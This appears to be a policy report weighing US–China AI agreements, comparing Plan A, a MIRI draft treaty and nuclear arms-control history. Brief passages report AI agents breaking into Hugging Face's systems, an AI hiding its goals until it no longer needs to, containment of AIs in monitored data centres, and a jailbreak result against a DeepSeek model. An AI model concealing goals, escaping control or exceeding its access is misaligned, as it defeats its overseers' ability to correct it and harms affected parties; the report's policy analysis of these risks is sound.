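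Plan A offers the two countries something close to a tie. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of the plan, the AI Futures Project expects China to accept because its leaders would share American worries about safety and social disruption. They would also know that they were losing, so an enforced tie would suit them.

The critical essay *AI 2040* doubts that China will see itself as losing. The essay put the American lead at about eight months in July 2026, and it is unclear whether that lead will grow or whether eight months would be enough for the United States to dominate. Even if it is enough, Beijing might not realize this in time. China leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and the essay calls it "a rising and confident power". Such a country may not believe that being a few months behind in one technology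 could ruin it, yet Plan A asks it to accept extraordinarily intrusive inspections.

One of the plan's authors conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a short gap could be fatal. But the author added that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal, because whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want one.

That reply addresses the first possibility better than the second. If China catches up, Washington has less to lose from a tie. If China is behind but doesn't think it matters, neither government feels that it is losing, and the reply gives no reason for either to ask for a deal. This seems quite possible, given how small a gap China's state press reports. Fear of catastrophe would then have to motivate a deal, as fear of defeat does in Plan A. The scenario relies on such fear to motivate the American government,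 which concludes from several alarming new models that it has no control over events while the race continues.

### The case for keeping an American lead

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would need to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation.

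The paper's first argument concerns how China's government would use the most capable AI. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data.

Anthropic also thinks a lead would make development safer, because if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The paper says Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When an American government test used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for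 American models. The paper adds that talks with China would go best from a position of strength. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also says a longer lead would provide time and leverage.

The safety argument is serious, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. Suppose a country racing alone could be careful and faced a 20% risk, while a close race carried a 60% risk. Racing against a restrained rival would again be worth 80, more than the 60 from an agreement, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic would benefit commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

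ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the idea of a short decisive window. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper moved the date to 2028. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a lead in models would turn into military domination and how China would react if it saw that coming. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach risks conflict and obstructs a global safety framework.

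Anthropic's position has since moved somewhat. In September Amodei proposed slowing down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted the United States to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that they complied. In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wanted to keep the export controls. His plan would slow both countries but leave the United States ahead, and Salib expects China to refuse that kind of deal.

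### The case that nobody can win safely

Dario Amodei has called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, gain military superiority and then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that this strategy of keeping a lead virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety.

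Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either builds it, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks so because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling it, and argues that a company with a good plan would have no reason to hide it, since it would want its competitors to control their AGI even if they won the race.

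Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, such as finding drugs or driving cars. National regulators would approve AI much as they approve medicines and aircraft. They would block AGI until its developers could quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

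In the worked example, this amounts to saying that p is close to 100%. Racing is then worth almost nothing, so a country gives up very little by holding back, even if its rival doesn't. The proposal is much less persuasive to a government that puts p at 20%, because that government would see its rival's ban on AGI as a chance to win.

Noosphere89, a commenter on the essay, attributed the disagreement to the risk of permanent authoritarian rule instead. The commenter wrote that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, but probably thinks such rule is far more likely if nobody acts to prevent it. On that view, losing the race could be worse than the 10 points in the example. If defeat counted as −100, even at a 60% risk of catastrophe a country would have to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 47%.

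## Have rival powers jointly held back a technology before?

The closest precedent is the joint effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Although they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, they drafted a treaty together, coordinated their export rules and shared intelligence. They did much less to limit their own nuclear weapons, so the precedent is better evidence that rivals can keep a technology from others than that they can agree to stop developing it themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

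### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In March 1946 a group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the first serious proposal for international control of atomic energy, which would have restrained every country. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a United Nations authority would have owned all the raw material for bombs and done all the dangerous work itself. The authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would have handed over its bombs in stages.

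Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, called it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had made the plan much harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. The Soviet Union would also have to submit to a survey of its resources before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process.

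Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that all countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that each country punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs. Each side's proposal therefore required the other to take the main risk first. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

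Zaidi and Dafoe think mistrust, conflicts elsewhere and other problems would probably have made the talks fail, so fairer terms might not have saved them. Still, the Soviets objected to a plan that seemed to lock in American dominance, and Salib expects a similar objection from China.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a narrower aim. Countries signed it in 1968, it took effect in 1970, and it now has 191 parties, according to Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, could keep theirs. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear powers would work towards disarmament, according to *The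 Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty.

That promise had no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the other members. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors originally concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq hid a large weapons programme from them until after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 countries have been able to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test for traces of nuclear material outside declared sites.

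The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone. In 1992 its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, of the more than 30 countries that have explored building nuclear weapons, only nine have them today.

### Superpower collusion

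One explanation of this success is that most countries join the treaty willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. Another is that the nuclear powers act as a cartel and impose the treaty on everybody else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the treaty needs both willing members and coercion. Some countries want nuclear weapons whatever their neighbours do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. But coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most countries comply willingly. Those countries are more willing to comply if they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours too.

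The United States and the Soviet Union needed each other's cooperation to punish countries that sought nuclear weapons. If only one of them had punished these countries, it would have carried the whole burden, and the other could have taken advantage.

Much of the pressure fell on allies. The United States offered its allies protection and stationed nuclear weapons on some of their territory to give them less reason to build their own. Chatham House notes that when South Korea and Taiwan tried to build nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, Washington made them stop.

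The superpowers also restricted nuclear exports. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, recount that US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger feared looking like "everyone's maiden aunt" if the United States pressed for stricter export rules. His staff suggested getting Soviet support first. Soviet export policy was already at least as strict as America's, and the two countries helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 members by 2018.

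Their most striking joint operation came in August 1977. The Soviet Union discovered, probably through a spy, that South Africa was building a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and told Washington at the risk of exposing its source. American intelligence confirmed the report, and the United States and its allies pressed South Africa until it stopped preparing the test. But the operation did not end the weapons programme, and South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret.

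Scholars disagree about why the superpowers began to collude. Coe and Vaynman stress the superpowers' bad experience with France and China, which became more troublesome allies after they got the bomb. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fear of a West German bomb and on each superpower's growing ability to destroy the other. Nuti's explanation is less encouraging for joint limits on AI, because an American government that believes it is winning would have less reason to collude with China.

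One question raised in the same forum is whether China would want to enforce non-proliferation with the United States, as the Soviet Union did. It might if both countries saw AGI elsewhere as a threat to their own position. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that US–Soviet arms control was partly a way to contain challenges to the two countries' joint dominance. China denounced that arrangement in the 1960s and joined the NPT only in 1992, so it might be uncomfortable running a similar one with the United States.

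### Why great powers rarely limit their own arms

Countries waste money when they arm against each other, since they could keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is only part of the reason, because a country could let inspectors in to prove that it was complying. But inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see secrets that would help an attacker.

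In the paper's model, one country might arm and another monitors it. An agreement can hold only if monitoring is good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of the model, ignoring the lower value of future payoffs, shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 5 a month, has a 10% chance of success each month and would be worth 500 if it succeeded. The expected gain from a month of cheating is 45. The country loses the agreement, which is worth 100 to it, if the programme succeeds and becomes known or if monitors catch it first. If monitors have a probability d of catching an unfinished programme each month, the expected loss is 100 × (0.1 + 0.9d). This loss exceeds the expected gain if d is at least 39%.

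If the weapon is worth 800 instead, d has to be at least 72%. Suppose that monitoring with a detection rate above 60% would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. The two countries could then agree to ban the weapon worth 500, but not the one worth 800.

A country could gain much more by cheating on an AGI agreement than on most weapons agreements, so monitoring would probably have to be very intrusive. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when each side already has many. An AI agreement that let both countries keep strong systems might also be easier to monitor than a ban, unless a small secret lead could quickly become a large one.

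The paper tests the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspections could have shown what they were making. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were.

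In the starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam personally. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

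But better inspection methods can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. Later, negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would detect banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Monitoring AI chips would similarly require a way to detect a forbidden training run without exposing a company's model or an army's plans.

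### Agreements that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

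Soviet leaders had little reason to fear detection, and many officials suspected that the United States was cheating too. Countries later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this same conflict between transparency and security.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed even though inspections were working reasonably well. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but had no similar access to military bases, where they might have gathered information useful for bombing Iran. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions,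 objecting that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. China was a party to the deal, so it has good reason to ask what would stop a future president from leaving an AI agreement.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

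The newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a while, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has long refused to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). A two-country limit on AI could face the same problem if a third country began to catch up.

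Hostility between rival powers makes agreements fragile, but history doesn't suggest that it makes them impossible. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that agreements with China and Russia can't work because those countries want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it. But the Soviet Union also wanted to overturn it, and it still cooperated on the NPT and eliminated its intermediate-range missiles.

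### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Like bomb material, chips are physical and hard to make, and their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little, unlike the compute needed for a given AI capability, and plutonium can't be copied the way a model's weights can.

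Nuclear tests are easy to detect. Seismometers can pick up an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, and American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from radioactive dust. A training run is harder to identify, because all work in a data centre uses electricity and produces heat. But a nuclear weapon can also escape detection if a country builds a simple one without testing the design, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

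Because AI has so many civilian uses, countries would give up more by limiting it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear technology had no clear economic value in the 1940s, while AI is already a major industry. The NPT could offer countries nuclear power without bombs because most reactors run on fuel that is unsuitable for weapons, but the same AI chips can run a hospital's software or train AGI. Civilian uses can also make it easier for a country to back down. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that a country caught pursuing weapons is more likely to stop if it can claim that its work was always peaceful. A government with an undeclared AI cluster could similarly say the cluster was for weather forecasting and then open it to inspectors.

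Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear programmes. The US and Chinese governments would therefore have to impose much of an AGI agreement on their own industries, while the NPT did not restrict the superpowers' weapons laboratories.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AGI may be the danger to the country that holds them. A nuclear weapon doesn't choose its own target, and a country that can retaliate after any attack gains less and less from additional warheads. Each superpower could therefore tolerate the other's arsenal while keeping the bomb from everyone else. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If AGI might also escape its owner's control, two countries that kept it for themselves would remain in danger from both programmes. They would then have a stronger reason for mutual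 restraint than the nuclear powers had, but they would have to act on it without an event like Hiroshima to convince them.

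## What agreements have been proposed?

Two proposals detail how the United States and China could limit AI development, both their own and everyone else's. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Plan A, from July 2026, would let AI keep improving at a pace both countries accept, with superintelligence arriving around 2040. Other researchers have proposed conditional treaties, which would restrict little until AI came close to an agreed danger threshold.

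### Who would run a halt?

Any country could join the MIRI treaty, but the United States and China would run it. At first they would be the only members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus and could admit other powers. A technical body would track chips and decide what counts as banned research, and either country could veto its decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of that body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

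Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably couldn't sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a separate agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### What would the treaty ban?

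The rules for training depend on the size of the run. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but a developer could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless either country objected. In a sister draft, *Article IV*, two-thirds of the council would have to agree to an exception. With two members, either country could still block one, but in a larger council China or the United States could be outvoted.

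Owners would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could train a modest model but would struggle to train a banned one. MIRI admits that inspectors would probably miss some clusters that small.

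The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it across many small clusters, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train could be trained on a single H100 in less than five hours, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

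Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because so few people do this kind of research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and officials could interview them and keep track of their jobs. This might work for large projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to catch a new approach to AI that needed only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. American courts could also be an obstacle. The United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech.

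### How would the halt begin and end?

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible route to the treaty. The two leaders would start with a joint declaration, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later, each government would confidentially tell the other once a year what its most consequential AI systems can do and where its data centres are. It would also give notice of large training runs. The two governments would negotiate the ban and test the inspections it needs only after these steps.

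By December 2026 the two governments had a new incident channel that resembled the communication line in the sketch, but neither had promised to announce its training runs.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and a jointly monitored project would have to be ready to build it. Whether these conditions are met is largely a matter of judgement, and any amendment needs consensus, so either country could keep the halt going long after the other thought the problem was solved.

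A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build AGI would be unlikely to comply.

The treaty also leaves a risk from models that already exist. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running them because, in August 2025, the models didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. That assumption is much weaker now. By September 2026, Amodei was proposing a slowdown partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. If the treaty took effect now, inspectors would also have to check that nobody was using an existing model to do banned research, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run.

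### Why do the compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the compute thresholds in several earlier proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The loosest proposals would allow training up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

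| Proposal | Strict threshold (FLOP) | Above the threshold | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Banned | 28 hours |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Depends on tests for dangerous capabilities | 12 days |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Banned | 29 days |
| Two looser proposals | 10²⁷ | Banned | About 3 years |

The proposals differ mainly in whether they would let new models surpass existing ones. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars and takes a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4's training compute in 2023 was about twice PauseAI's limit. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow another generation of larger models, since it is about double the largest training run known in 2025.

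MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where it is sensible to brake hard. MIRI also assumed that the treaty would take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

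A higher limit gives up fewer of AI's benefits, and inspectors can spot 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips working on 10²⁴. The choice of limit also depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. Under the European Union's AI Act, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings extra duties rather than a ban, so a badly chosen number does less harm.

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would do little to stop AGI unless it fell every year or came with limits on research. Developers could keep improving their methods, and after two years they could use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that would take nearly 10²⁸ today. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has the same weakness, but it starts much further from the frontier.

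### How would Plan A work?

Plan A argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the same authors, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened.

Under the plan, the two governments would first order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check. They would also trace the chips already sold and move nearly all of them into monitored data centres called "whitesites". The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten, and nobody would train new models until then.

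From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba train more capable models in these data centres. The ceiling is on capability rather than compute, and both countries raise it at the same time. MIRI would also prefer to limit capability directly, but points out that nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained. Plan A accepts that risk and relies on secure data centres to contain a model that turns out to be dangerous.

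Companies would have to publish their research, including how they train their models, though not the weights. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that outsiders could then spot unsafe practices, the public could find out which values a company was training into its AI, and companies and countries that were behind could catch up. He wants them to catch up because he doesn't want a few chief executives or one president to control all of the most capable AI.

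In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities once it reaches about the level of the best human experts. The AIs then work on alignment inside data centres that they can't leave, while other AIs and people watch them for anything suspicious. Around 2040, if the methods have proved reliable, governments hand some powers to aligned AIs, including control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

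Plan A needs less central authority than the MIRI treaty. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can check the results. This may suit the Trump administration better, since Kratsios objected to "global governance", but the administration would still have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

### How likely is Plan A to happen, and to work?

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thinks every alternative is worse. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assumed the same 15% risk for an outright race, so Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about what happens without a deal.

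Much of the remaining danger comes from the unsolved problem of alignment. Kokotajlo suggests that a billion AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people might solve it in a few years, but only if they are honestly trying to help. An AI with other goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, and testing might not reveal them in time.

The plan would also allow enormous social disruption. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend". People are rich in this scenario, but so many rely on government payments that a great deal depends on governments staying honest.

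China might refuse an agreement for reasons that have little to do with safety. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that exposes their research, limits their military and weakens the Communist Party. China's reluctance to buy H200 chips on American terms gives this argument some support, though refusing chips is different from refusing protection from a catastrophe.

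### How would the two governments settle a dispute?

Plan A has no formal procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario's 2031 dispute over AI that learns on the job, the two presidents bargain until they agree. Plan A predicts that countries will generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* describes open research as the main way such rules would be decided, because everyone could see what the others were doing and object.

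The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that recognising a problem doesn't resolve it. Countries sign agreements partly to replace threats with rules, as they did when they gave the World Trade Organization a procedure for trade disputes. Under Plan A, each country could cripple the other's AI industry, but only by sacrificing its own. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It suggests that the lack of a dispute procedure is probably deliberate, because each country would reject any procedure that favoured the other, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

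A co-author of the plan answered that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure, but that case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present race. The critic replied that governments might not sign, because they would be accepting a definite new danger from a rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI.

In the interview, Kokotajlo says Plan A would be more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union than a treaty that two governments sign and then carry out separately. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and settle details as they arose. They could resolve many small disputes this way, but the wartime allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation collapsed soon after they defeated it.

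Under the MIRI treaty, a country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The case then goes to the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. If China blocked a ruling, the United States could give up or act alone, and the treaty permits attacks on AI facilities as a last resort.

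The treaty handles disputes about new methods better than disputes about breaches. If the two countries can't agree on whether to allow a method, it stays off the approved list. Plan A could adopt this rule and keep every important new method banned until both countries accept it. But each country could then hold up the other's progress for reasons unrelated to safety, which might make the deal less attractive to both.

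### Could a treaty wait until AI becomes dangerous?

Governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous might still agree on what to do when it does. An essay in the South China Morning Post proposes that Trump and Xi sign a treaty that restricts AI only when models come close to posing a global threat, such as escaping human control. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would decide when models had reached that point. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a similar treaty in which models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits. The institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

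A conditional treaty is the easiest kind of agreement to sign. In the earlier example, where Washington put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Beijing put it at 60%, the two couldn't agree on restraint. They might still both accept a conditional treaty, because Washington would expect it never to apply.

But the two governments would still disagree about what crosses the danger line. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, one government could have called it a loss of control and the other an accident that people contained within days. Better tests would help, but the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current ones can't certify a system as safe. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the results, and a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti therefore suggests designing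 tests that would convince almost any policymaker, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with an AI's help.

Scher and colleagues object that waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late, since a dangerous model is harder to control once it exists and by then there will be more chips to find. The value of a conditional treaty therefore depends on how far short of the danger its trigger is set. Such a treaty could still be useful if inspectors and monitoring equipment were already in place, because governments could then act within days instead of starting to negotiate.

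### A halt or a managed climb?

The more AI could otherwise achieve, the more a halt would give up. In Plan A's scenario, the American economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and AI helps to cure many diseases. Anyone who believes that forecast should think a halt lasting decades would give up a great deal. Existing models would remain in use under a halt, and Kokotajlo thinks that even without further progress they would change the world about as much as the internet did, over 20 years.

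Either agreement could collapse. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and prefers to use the time to advance alignment. Scher and colleagues answer that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

A collapse would probably be more dangerous under Plan A, because countries would have kept building data centres. Kokotajlo says they might then race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before, and he wants both sides to be able to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. A halt would avoid most of that growth if the council also limited chip production, as the treaty allows, but existing chips would remain. If China could run its roughly two million H100-equivalents as a single cluster, it would need less than six days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips are scattered and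 differ in design, so it would take longer, but perhaps not long enough for other countries to respond.

A country would gain more by cheating on a halt, such as the MIRI treaty, than by cheating on Plan A. Suppose China hid 1.5% of its chips, the share that Plan A says a search might miss. That would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform almost 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, nearly a thousand times what the MIRI treaty allows for one training run. Under Plan A, a secret project using the same chips would struggle even to keep up with legal Chinese data centres, which would have 66 times as much compute.

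This advantage fades once Plan A reaches its own pause in the mid-2030s. Legal projects then stop advancing, and a hidden project can use their published research to catch up. It would also be much closer to superintelligence than a project that cheated on an earlier halt. The AI Futures Project estimates that, without a deal, going from AI that matches top human experts to superintelligence would take about two months. A small hidden project would need far longer, but the pause would still be the most tempting time to cheat.

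The AI Futures Project itself says that people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to last and don't think more capable AI would help much with safety. Governments wouldn't have to settle that question first, because both designs begin by finding the chips and stopping new training. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh recommends that the United States start work now on a registry of AI chips and on equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh also suggests a first deal with China that would let each country see the other's progress and inspect its large data centres, without limiting either country.

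## What could be offered to countries that give up AGI?

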